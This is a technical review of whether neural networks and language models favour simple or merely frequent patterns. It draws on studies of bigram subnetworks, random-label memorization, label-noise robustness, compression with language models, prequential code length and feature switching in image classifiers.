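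The subnetwork was most compact around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions were closest to bigrams. It was still present at the end of training, at step 143,000, but more weights were then needed to reach the same accuracy. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in an untrained network, though less accurate ones, so the effect of removing the subnetwork is better evidence that the trained model depends on it. Without the subnetwork, the trained model produced incoherent text that repeated one common token, while removing a random set of weights of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore still depends on the bigram subnetwork after its overall predictions have moved away from bigrams.

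Chang and Bergen also searched for small subnetworks that matched the full model as closely as possible. When they allowed very few weights, the subnetworks' predictions were closer to bigram predictions than to the full model's. Bigrams are therefore a good use of a small number of weights, as one would expect if a network minimized the two-part code with a large penalty on L(M).

Some of the early behavior also persists in the full model's output. Michaelov and colleagues predicted each model's probabilities from single-word frequency, five-word frequency and similarity in meaning to the context. Single-word frequency kept a positive weight to the end of training, which they interpret as a sign that the models overpredict common words. Part of this weight may not be an error, however, because five-word counts are often sparse, and a good predictor would then fall back on single-word frequency.

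Even a lasting preference of this kind would not favor consistent content. A model at the unigram stage matches token frequencies without regard to context. In the arithmetic example, a model at the bigram stage that reads "17 + 25 =" bases its prediction on the equals sign alone, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, whether the wrong ones are random or follow a rule.

### Simplicity or frequency?

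Biderman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They suggest that networks may really be biased toward patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that the patterns nature or our data collection makes common may happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. Networks would then learn low-order statistics first without any bias toward simplicity.

The objection is especially strong for text, where an n-gram's length and frequency are linked. A pair of tokens is always at least as common as any longer run that contains it, because every occurrence of the run includes the pair. The n-gram results therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

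A result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, comes closer to doing so. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found that a diffusion model relied only on averages and covariances for about its first 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. They then analyzed a very small network on artificial d-dimensional inputs, which were random noise except along two hidden directions. The inputs varied more than the noise along one direction, which is detectable from pairwise statistics. They varied as much as the noise along the other but had a different distribution, which is detectable only from fourth-order statistics.

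Every input contained both signals, so neither was more frequent. The network still learned the pairwise signal from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but it needed at least on the order of d³ examples to learn the fourth-order signal. If d is 100, the fourth-order signal takes about 10,000 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Frequency alone therefore can't explain the order in which this network learned the signals. When the two signals were correlated, the network could learn the fourth-order signal from a number of examples proportional to d too. The proofs cover one simple network and continuous inputs, and nobody has shown that they extend to transformers trained on text.

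A direct test for language models would plant two patterns in a training text, each followed by the token A or B. In the first, the answer depends on a single token, and an arbitrary list assigns A or B to each of the 1,024 possible tokens. In the second, the answer follows ten tokens that are each 0 or 1, and it is A if the number of 1s is even and B if it is odd. Ten such tokens have 1,024 combinations, so both patterns have the same number of contexts, and an experimenter can make all of them equally common. Knowing either pattern saves one bit per answer.

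If only frequency mattered, the model would learn both patterns at the same time. If low order mattered, it would learn the list first, because the list involves two tokens at a time and the odd-even rule involves eleven (any nine of the ten digits give no information about the answer). If short description mattered, it would learn the odd-even rule first, because the rule fits in a sentence and the list takes about 1,024 bits. The experimenter could then measure how much extra frequency offsets the difference by making the slower pattern more common until the model learned both together.

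The test would also separate two meanings of "simple", low-order and consistent, that the ordering experiments don't distinguish. The list has a lower order than the odd-even rule, even though the list is scattered content and the rule is consistent. The bigram table that language models learn first is also more like a phone book than a rule, with a separate entry for each token in the vocabulary. If the result of Bardone and colleagues carries over, a model would learn the list well before the rule, so the order of learning would favor scattered content.

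Many rules in real text are easier to find than the odd-even rule because they produce correlations between pairs of tokens. Addition has both kinds of structure. If the digits are random, the last digit of one number doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum without the last digit of the other number. But the first digit of each number helps predict how large the sum will be, even on its own.

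## Training on wrong labels, random and systematic

If some labels in a training set are random, the set contains both consistent and inconsistent content. Experimenters can choose how many wrong labels to include and whether to make them random or systematic.

### Networks can memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that image networks have room to memorize a long list of exceptions, so a lack of room cannot explain why they would learn rules instead. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label from the ten classes and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A network with about 1.65 million weights learned all 50,000 labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78 percent, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75 percent when it trained on the true labels. On ImageNet,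 which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels.

Random labels don't compress, so storing them for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. The networks learned them in only a small multiple of the time they needed for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labeling of n inputs of d numbers each. The simplicity bias of random networks therefore doesn't stop gradient descent from finding a complicated function that memorizes the labels when no simple one fits them.

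The network began to fit the random labels only after several passes through the data, in which each image kept the same label. This agrees with the arithmetic example, where memorizing a wrong answer helps only if the same answer comes up again.

Memorizing labels doesn't always prevent a network from learning more general knowledge. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained on random labels with data augmentation (altered copies of each image, such as crops) still learned useful visual features, and only their last layers fit the random labels.

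### Real patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to between 20 and 80 percent of the training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and left the rest correct. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fit most of their training labels, then declined as they fit the random ones.

Over the same period, the learned functions became more complex. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by the share of images whose predicted class flips after a change too small for a person to notice. This share rose sharply as the networks moved from learning the real pattern to memorizing the noise. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, slowed the memorization of random labels with little harm to learning from real ones.

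Frequency could explain this order just as well as simplicity. If there are ten classes and 80 percent of the labels are random, the right class gets 28 percent of the labels (the 20 percent that aren't random plus a tenth of the random ones), while each wrong class gets 8 percent. A network that first learned the most common label for each kind of image would also learn the real pattern before the noise.

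Theory for a simpler case gives a similar result. Deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step, learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that they therefore memorize noise late. A correlation can be strong because many examples share it.

### Many wrong labels for each right one

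In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the number of correct labels fixed and added more and more random ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a four-layer convolutional network still classified 91 percent of MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85 percent accuracy with 10 random labels for every correct one.

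Counting labels explains much of what looks like a strong preference for the truth in these results. With ten classes and 20 random labels for each clean one, each class gets 2 random labels on average. The right class also gets the clean label, so it has 3 of the 21 labels and every other class has 2. With 100 random labels, the count is 11 to 10. On average, the right class stays one label ahead however many random labels the experimenter adds.

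Rolnick and colleagues derived the loss for this kind of noise. With α random labels per clean one and m classes, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of

(1 + α/m) / (1 + α).

This is frequency matching again. For α = 20 and m = 10, the formula gives 3/21, or about 14 percent. Accuracy counts only the class with the highest probability, so a network could score 100 percent while giving every right answer a probability of 14 percent. The high accuracies therefore don't show that networks give right labels more probability than their share of the training labels. When errors are scattered, the right label can come out on top just by being the most common one, as it did against random wrong answers in the arithmetic example.

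### Wrong labels that agree with one another

The correct class is no longer the most common label if the wrong labels favor a particular class. The table shows the average count per 21 labels, one of which is clean.

| The other 20 labels | Right class | One chosen wrong class | Each remaining class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 random, 1 on the chosen class | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
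| 20 on the chosen class | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Random labels are spread evenly across the classes and favor none of them, so one systematic wrong label per clean label is enough to tie the wrong class with the correct one. If each clean label comes with 20 wrong ones, all for the same class, that class has 20 of the 21 labels, and a network that picked the most common label would choose it every time.

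Rolnick and colleagues tested part of this range on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one. They started with evenly spread noise and gradually skewed it until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two labels were nearly equally common. Favoring a wrong class that networks easily confuse with the right one made little difference. They did not test cases where the wrong label was more common, so the last row of the table is a prediction from the loss.

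A bias toward simplicity would not help a network learn the right class when labels are systematically wrong, since "call every 3 an 8" is as consistent a rule as the correct one. Methods for cleaning up noisy data have the same weakness if they assume that networks fit the correct labels first. According to *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020), these methods often work better on random noise than on noise that depends on the class or the individual image, which is more realistic.

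### Pooling labels across similar images

Plurality does not explain everything, because the right class is ahead only on average. Suppose one image has its clean label and 20 random ones. The right class would have more of these 21 labels than any other class only about one time in six, since chance usually gives at least one wrong class more than the expected 2. If we pooled the labels of 100 images of the same digit, the right class would have about 300 and each wrong class about 200, give or take 13 or so, so a wrong class would almost never win.

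A network can therefore benefit from correct labels being the most common only if it treats similar images alike instead of storing a separate answer for each. It needs some simplicity bias of this kind as well as a plurality of correct labels.

Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labeled digits and added noisy labels either to the same images or to other images, each used only once. In the second version, a mislabeled image never appears with its correct label, so the network can learn the correct label only from other images. Test accuracy was essentially the same in both versions.

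Pooling also explains how much clean data was needed. The right class's lead grows in proportion to the number of clean labels n, while the chance variation in the counts grows with the square root of αn. To keep the lead equally large relative to that variation, n must grow in proportion to α. On MNIST, reaching 90 percent accuracy took 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels for each, and 10,000 with 50. Across all the noise levels tested, the number of clean labels needed grew slightly faster than α.

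A network can combine the labels of many examples without finding a short description of the data. A k-nearest-neighbors classifier stores every training example and labels a new image by a vote among the k most similar ones. Arpit and colleagues call it a paradigmatic case of memorization, yet it tolerates scattered errors because correctly labeled neighbors outvote them. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN Depends on its Concentration* (2018) found that neural networks similarly tolerate errors spread among the images but do much worse when the errors cluster among similar ones. Noise tolerance is therefore good evidence that networks generalize from neighboring examples, but weaker evidence that they prefer short programs.

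### Right labels on noisy inputs

Pooling can also erase a rule. In *Trapped by Simplicity* (2026), Peters, Deng and colleagues kept every label correct and corrupted the inputs. They computed each label from a string of bits, flipped each bit with probability p, and trained small transformers on the corrupted strings with their original labels. They then tested whether the transformers had learned the function that produced the labels from the clean strings.

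Suppose the label is 1 when at least two of four bits are 1, and each bit is flipped with probability p = 0.32. When the noisy input is 1000, the original string had at least two 1s about 54 percent of the time, so the best guess is 1, although the label for a clean 1000 is 0. The best predictor for noisy inputs outputs 0 only for 0000, whereas the true function outputs 0 for five of the sixteen strings. Even a perfect learner with unlimited noisy data would therefore learn the simpler function and get a quarter of the clean strings wrong.

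Peters and colleagues measure simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of bits in a string that would change the output if flipped alone. In the example, sensitivity drops from 1.5 for the true function to 0.5 for the best noisy predictor. For a random function of n bits, where n is large, they show that the best noisy predictor has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) arccos[2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)].

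At p = 0.2 this is about 0.34n, compared with n/2 for the random function itself.

The researchers trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depended on only some of the input bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, with little overfitting. Their accuracy on clean inputs was worse when the true function was much more sensitive than the best predictor for noisy inputs, and it fell as that gap grew. This alone does not show that simplicity bias was the cause, because the simpler function also tended to have lower error on noisy data, and any learner that minimized error would choose it.

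To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a task in which both functions had nearly equal error. The label was 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits were 1, and p was 0.2. The best predictor on noisy strings is a simpler function that also answers 1 when two bits are 1. By direct calculation, both functions are right on about 62 percent of noisy strings, with the simpler one ahead by only 0.4 percentage points. The transformers moved toward the simpler function. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, some transformers learned the true function, though only for a narrow range of weights on that term. The data were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that a bias toward low sensitivity contributed to the failure.

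The same bias helps when the true function is also the best predictor for noisy inputs. This is the case for majority functions over an odd number of bits, where the median transformer did better at modest noise levels than the best of 300 LSTMs (an older type of network that reads its input in sequence). The LSTMs also failed on the trap, but they did so by memorizing the training data.

Natural text may not be noisy enough to cause this failure. In the random-function experiments, the true function was usually still the best predictor when fewer than about 10 percent of the bits were flipped. Peters and colleagues tested only independent flips in random strings. Still, arithmetic is the kind of rule most at risk, because changing one digit of a problem changes its answer.

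### A perfect rule among weak cues

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested whether simple but unreliable cues can keep a network from finding a perfect rule. Each input contained six strings of bits, and the cue in each string was whether a hidden half of its bits had an odd or even number of 1s. This cue matched the label 60 percent of the time in each of five short strings and always in the sixth, which was up to 14 bits long. A majority vote of the five weak cues is right about 68 percent of the time, so the perfect rule gives a much lower loss.

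With 8,000 training examples, both a transformer and a plain multilayer network fit almost all the training data but mostly failed to use the perfect rule once its string reached 10 bits. With fresh examples at every step, the plain network improved, while the transformer often got worse. The obstacle is the rule's high order, meaning that the label depends on all the bits in the string together. Predictiveness can't explain the failure, because the cue that the transformer missed was the most predictive one, and description length can't explain it either, because an odd-even rule is short.

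The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the plain network and used different regularization and a different learning rate. Some of its failures came from slow learning. In a simpler experiment with one perfect 18-bit cue and 80,000 examples, the transformer was still at chance after 10,000 steps but learned the rule perfectly when allowed up to 100,000.

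## Language models used as text compressors

A language model's log loss on a text is also the length of the file when the text is compressed with that model, not counting the model itself. Because the model is left out, this equivalence doesn't fully support some researchers' inference that training must favor compressible content.

### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding turns a whole text into one number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

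Suppose the model gives the first token a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. If the first token is assigned the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1, the encoder keeps 0 to 32/64. If the second is assigned the third quarter of that, 16/64 to 24/64 remains. If the third is assigned the sixth eighth of that, 21/64 to 22/64 remains. The final interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64 wide. It contains exactly the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.010101, so the six bits 010101 identify it. The log losses of the three tokens are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which also add up to 6.

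The decoder runs the same model, so it makes the same first division. The number lies in the lower half, so the decoder outputs the first token. It then feeds that token to the model to get the next division.

Intervals rarely line up this neatly with binary fractions, so the code for a whole text can be up to two bits longer than its log loss. Giving each token its own codeword would waste far more bits, because every codeword is at least one bit long, while a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of only 0.15 bits.

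A compressor can also be used to make predictions. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 1/8. In *Language Modeling is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used gzip, a common compression program, in this way to complete half-finished photographs. The results were noisier than a language model's.

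### Compression rates with and without the weights

Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, grayscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They used Chinchilla, a family of language models with up to 70 billion weights, and small transformers that they trained on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. LZMA2 is a stronger general-purpose compressor than gzip, and PNG and FLAC are standard formats for images and audio.

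| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion weights | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

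The largest version of Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although it had trained mainly on text. The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's performance to in-context learning, because compression improved as the model read further into each 2,048-byte chunk.

The result for images and speech may not be robust. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested open models, including Llama 2, on photographs and audio from the BBC. They report in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* that all the models failed to compress the raw bytes. In the earlier study, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had compressed images to 53.4 percent of their original size.

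Counting the weights as part of the compressed size reverses the ranking on text. At two bytes per weight, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of text being compressed. The small transformer takes up 6.4 megabytes and beats LZMA2 even with its weights counted. The best model size grows with the amount of data. If the rates in the table held for longer texts, the largest Chinchilla would need about 950 gigabytes of text to beat LZMA2, and about 6,600 to beat the 7-billion-weight version. Language models train on trillions of tokens, which take up several terabytes, so on a corpus of that size a large model can plausibly save more space than its weights take up.

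Good compression doesn't show that a model has learned mostly rules. Li and colleagues measured how well models compressed text from each month between 2017 and 2023. The first LLaMA models did sharply worse on BBC news from after 2020, roughly when their training data ended, and Llama 2 did worse on BBC news from after its cutoff in September 2022. The rules of English did not change on those dates, so part of the better compression of earlier news probably came from stored details about people and events.

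### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed for recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about 3 points. The relationship was much weaker when the text did not match the skill tested, as with web pages and mathematics scores.

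Huang and colleagues did not count the size of the weights, arguing that it becomes negligible when a model compresses enough text. Their finding is therefore about accurate prediction, and would be the same whether the better models had found shorter rules or stored more facts.

A later experiment found that better compression can come with lower benchmark scores. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of 20 million to 750 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of books and varied only the length of the context window. The models had the lowest loss on a set of language-modeling tests, and so compressed text best, with windows of about 8,192 tokens, but their accuracy on questions they had to answer from memory peaked at about 2,048.

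Uzunoglu and colleagues offer two reasons. Test questions are short, so training on long windows may prepare a model for them less well. A model can also lower its loss by reading information from the context instead of storing it. Fine-tuning experiments support the second reason: models trained with more relevant documents in the context did worse when those documents were missing. Whether training stores a piece of content thus depends partly on what else is in the context, as well as on how compressible the content is.

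### What log loss leaves out

Delétang and colleagues say language models are trained with "a maximum-compression objective," but this objective doesn't count the model's own length. Suppose one model computes sums by a short procedure and another looks them up in a table with a billion entries. If the two models assign identical probabilities to the training tokens, they have the same log loss.

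Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits different codes take to send the true training labels of CIFAR-10 to a receiver who already has the images. Listing the labels without a model takes 166,000 bits, the same as for random labels. Sending a trained network takes far more, over 428 million bits at 32 bits per weight and over 14 million with one of the best methods for shrinking networks. A prequential code, in which the receiver repeats the training instead of receiving the weights, takes only 45,300 bits, and the resulting network classified 93.3 percent of test images correctly.

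### Why slow learning costs bits

Pretraining in a single pass over the data is close to prequential coding, because training computes the loss on each batch before the model learns from it. The sum of those losses is therefore a prequential code length, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains.

Slow learning makes this code longer. Suppose each answer is one of sixteen strings, so that encoding an answer takes 4 bits with a model that hasn't learned the rule and almost none with a model that has. A model that finds the rule after 100 problems needs 400 bits to encode the answers up to that point, and one that finds it after 1,000 needs 4,000. The two models may end up with the same weights and final loss, but the slower one produces a code 3,600 bits longer.

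On a plot of loss against data, the area between the curve and its final level is the number of extra bits needed to encode the data while the model is learning. Marty and colleagues use this area as the model's description length when they predict which features a classifier will rely on. It can be far smaller than the model's weights. If a model with 70 billion weights averaged 0.1 bits per token above its final loss over a trillion tokens, the area would be 12.5 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the weights' 140 gigabytes.

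In a single pass, consistent content has an advantage over errors that never recur, because learning a rule lowers the loss on every later problem it covers. Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model has absorbed as the prequential code length minus the final model's loss on fresh data. For random labels the difference is close to zero, because fresh labels are as unpredictable at the end of training as at the start.

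However, this advantage comes from reuse. Once the model has stored an arbitrary fact that a thousand documents repeat, that fact also lowers the loss on later text. A rule is reused more because it covers many different statements, so counting bits this way does not separate the effect of consistency from that of frequency.

A single pass over the data also does not make training minimize the area under the loss curve. Each gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch, regardless of how many bits the run has already used. Engineers do select for a small area when they choose architectures and learning rates by how fast the loss falls, so their choices may introduce some pressure toward short prequential codes.

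Prequential code length also need not correspond to program length, because it measures how easily a particular network learns something. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) presents prequential coding as formalizing the intuition that simple models generalize better and so reduce their prediction error quickly. The odd-even rule is a counterexample. In Paren's simpler experiment, the transformer was still at chance after 10,000 steps. If every step used fresh examples, the prequential code for such a learner would be at least 10,000 bits long, even though the rule fits in a sentence.

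### Does a short code predict generalization?

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), Yang and colleagues define regret as the prequential code length minus the final model's log loss on the same training data. They prove that, on average, regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, and they use this result to derive a bound on test error.

The theorem requires the trained network to fit its training labels closely without memorizing them so thoroughly that the weights reveal the labels. It defines description length using a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training algorithm often produces, so a network with a short description in this code can have a long one in any ordinary programming language.

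Yang and colleagues computed the regret for 540 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Its correlation with the gap between training and test performance was 0.92, compared with 0.25 or less for an existing measure of how much information the weights hold about the data. A high correlation is partly expected because, apart from the first block, a prequential code consists of losses on data the network has not yet trained on. Subtracting the training loss therefore gives something close to the gap itself.

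The paper leaves language models to future work and notes that large-scale pretraining matches the theorem's main assumption poorly. The theorem suits networks that fit nearly every label, but a language model's loss stays well above zero because much of any text is unpredictable.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

A bolder argument holds that training on log loss already approximates the ideal preference for short programs. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability

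M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Short programs dominate the sum. Predictions from M are nearly unbeatable, because on any text M's total log loss exceeds that of a rival computable predictor by at most the length of the rival's program.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, construct a program that outputs a text x. The program consists of a language model with its weights, the arithmetic code for x, the number of tokens to decode, and a random seed for continuing the text. Lower loss shortens the arithmetic code. Summing 2^(−program length) over all seeds gives a quantity that never exceeds Solomonoff's prior, M(x), and grows as the loss falls. Wan and Mei conclude that training approximates this prior and that next-token prediction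 approximates Solomonoff induction.

The proof counts only three of the four parts. Wan and Mei treat the trained weights as part of the machine that runs the programs, so the weights don't add to the programs' length. This is valid in theory because changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. But that constant is the L(M) that log loss omits, and for a model with 70 billion weights it is about 1.1 trillion bits.

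The bound is also only a lower bound. A quantity that increases while staying below M(x) gets closer to M(x), but it may remain very far away. The same reasoning would apply to gzip, since any improvement to gzip also shortens some programs. The programs in Wan and Mei's sum all contain the same model and differ only in the seed, so the sum does not weight competing explanations of the text by length, which Solomonoff's prior does.

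In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reject the claim on similar grounds, arguing that log loss fits the next-token probabilities in the data and includes no weighting by program length. They also tested 26 language models on streams of digits produced by small programs, comparing each model with a simple code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that mixes many hypotheses and gives this code a weight of 0.10 never uses more than log₂ 10 (3.32) bits above what the code uses. After 24 digits, the best model had used 4.5 bits more than the code, and the median model 36.5 bits more.

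The 3.32-bit threshold is stricter than Solomonoff's guarantee, which allows a shortfall as large as the length of the counting program. Missing the threshold therefore doesn't rule out a mixture that gives the code less weight. Over 256 digits, the three best models leveled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as such a mixture would. Most of the others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence against the claim, although 256 digits is a short run.

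Even a perfect Solomonoff predictor would eventually match frequencies. Wan and Mei cite a theorem for binary sequences drawn from a computable distribution μ. The expected sum of squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, over an endless sequence, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) K(μ) + c,

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ and c is a constant. Suppose μ takes 1,000 bits to describe and gives right answers half the time. Ignoring c, the predictor could give right answers a probability of 0.8 on no more than about 3,900 occasions on average.

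### Lossy compression inside the network

Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, keeps only the information that matters for some purpose. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, apply this idea to a language model's representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from a text. They estimate how much information the representations carry about the preceding tokens and how much about the tokens that follow. A representation is optimally compressed when the two amounts are equal, so that everything it retains about the input helps with prediction.

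In OLMo2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, both amounts rose early in pretraining. The model then slowly lost information about the input and approached the optimum as its loss leveled off. Models with fewer than 7 billion weights compressed little in this later phase. Across six families of models, those closer to the optimum tended to score higher on benchmarks.

Most of these estimates use single tokens as stand-ins for the text before and after, and the longest stand-in is four tokens, so they can't show whether a model has compressed a regularity that runs across many documents. The measure also doesn't account for the complexity of the mapping from text to representation. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an encoder memorized the answers to its training examples and still counted as compressed. A lookup table that discards the wording of each question and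 keeps only the listed answer would be optimal by this measure, even if the answers followed no rule.

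## An image classifier that switches features as data grows

If training minimized the total length of the two-part code, a network would learn a short, rough rule from a small dataset and a longer, more accurate one from a large dataset. Marty and colleagues calculated the dataset size at which a small image classifier should make this switch and compared the prediction with what trained networks did.

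### When a longer rule pays for itself

For a model p and the labels of N examples, the two-part code has a fixed cost of L(p) bits and a further cost for each label. Part of the cost per label is unavoidable, because even the true probabilities leave some labels uncertain. That part is the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves

L(p) + N × D(p),

where D(p) is the excess data cost, the average number of bits per example that p wastes compared with the true probabilities.

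Now compare a simple rule, with costs L₁ and D₁, and a complex rule that takes more bits to describe (L₂) but wastes fewer (D₂). Their totals are equal when L₁ + N D₁ = L₂ + N D₂, which gives

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

Suppose the simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 excess bits per example, while the complex rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The switch to the complex rule then comes at 1,000 / 0.1 = 10,000 examples.

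| Examples | Simple rule, total bits | Complex rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | 11,100 |

If both rules predict equally well, the denominator is zero and the simple rule wins however much data there is.

### Colored digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues built their images from EMNIST, a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5, which depends only on its shape. They also colored each digit red or green and added a watermark, a column of 32 binary pixels along the right edge. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colors were reversed. Each environment had its own bank of random watermarks, so a watermark identified only the environment.

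In one scenario, color is a simple shortcut and shape is the true cause of the label. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data without determining it, so it fails when the correlation changes. Three quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no informative watermarks, so color predicted the label correctly 75 percent of the time, and shape always did. A predictor that knows only the color has an average loss of about 0.81 bits per label.

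The other scenario sets the true cause against a complex cue specific to one environment. The two environments were equally common, so color alone didn't predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15 percent of the labels, so shape predicted the label correctly 85 percent of the time and left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. They colored the digits according to the labels after flipping, so color and environment together always determined the label. A network that uses only shape can't predict which labels were flipped, but a network that also uses color can if it memorizes which of 100 watermarks belong to which environment. No rule connects the watermarks in a bank, so this is scattered content.

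To estimate each feature's model cost and data cost, the researchers shuffled all the other features among the images and trained networks on the result. The model cost is the extra prequential loss while the network learns the feature, and the data cost is the loss on held-out images from the original mixture. The researchers also included partly learned versions of each feature, such as only the rough outlines of digits. These have a lower model cost and a higher data cost than the fully learned feature.

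They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes. To see which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy.

### Predicted and observed switches

In the shortcut scenario, networks trained on few images relied on color, and those trained on more relied on shape. In the watermark scenario, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and with more data the networks relied on the watermarks instead. More data therefore made networks more robust in the shortcut scenario but less robust in the watermark scenario, where memorized watermarks are useless in an environment with new ones.

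Across all configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. As the formula predicts, the networks switched to shape earlier when color was less reliable, and to watermarks earlier when shape was less reliable. Larger watermark banks should delay the switch because they raise the model cost. The paper's text agrees, but one figure caption states the opposite. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks switched gradually.

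The agreement is striking because the loss these networks minimized had no term for L(p), apart from a slight penalty on large weights. But complexity here means how hard a feature is to learn. Yang and colleagues describe estimating a model's size from a prequential code as heuristic, since the code encodes only labels, not weights. Their theorem would not cover a network that relies on shape when 15 percent of the labels are flipped, unless the network memorized the exceptions.

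A simpler rule might also fit the data, namely that a network relies on whichever feature currently gives it the lowest loss on new images. The compression rule is similar, but it compares the features' total losses so far instead of their current losses. This is because, by a line of calculus, the half-learned version of a feature with the shortest total description at N examples is the one trained on exactly N, and the two parts of that description add up to the total loss over those N examples (if the loss is the same on shuffled and original images).

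If a network learns nothing about shape from its first 1,000 images, losing 1 bit on each, and then makes no more errors, the simpler rule predicts a switch from color to shape at 1,000 images. The compression rule predicts it at 1,000 / 0.81, or about 1,230. A correlation across configurations would barely distinguish the two rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ease of learning and predictive advantage together determine the switch, but weaker evidence that networks minimize a description length.

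The setting is also narrow. Each candidate model uses a single type of cue, but most real tasks have several overlapping features that are each partly predictive, and the shortest description may combine them. The images are 32 pixels wide and the networks are plain, partly because estimating description lengths requires training a new network from scratch at every dataset size.

### Networks that ignored the better feature

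An older, well-known result appears to contradict the idea of a switch. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks could rely on the simplest feature alone.

In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the images did not change their accuracy, while shuffling the digits lowered it to chance. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The formula predicts that the networks would rely on the digits at every dataset size, because the digits were simpler and at least as predictive.

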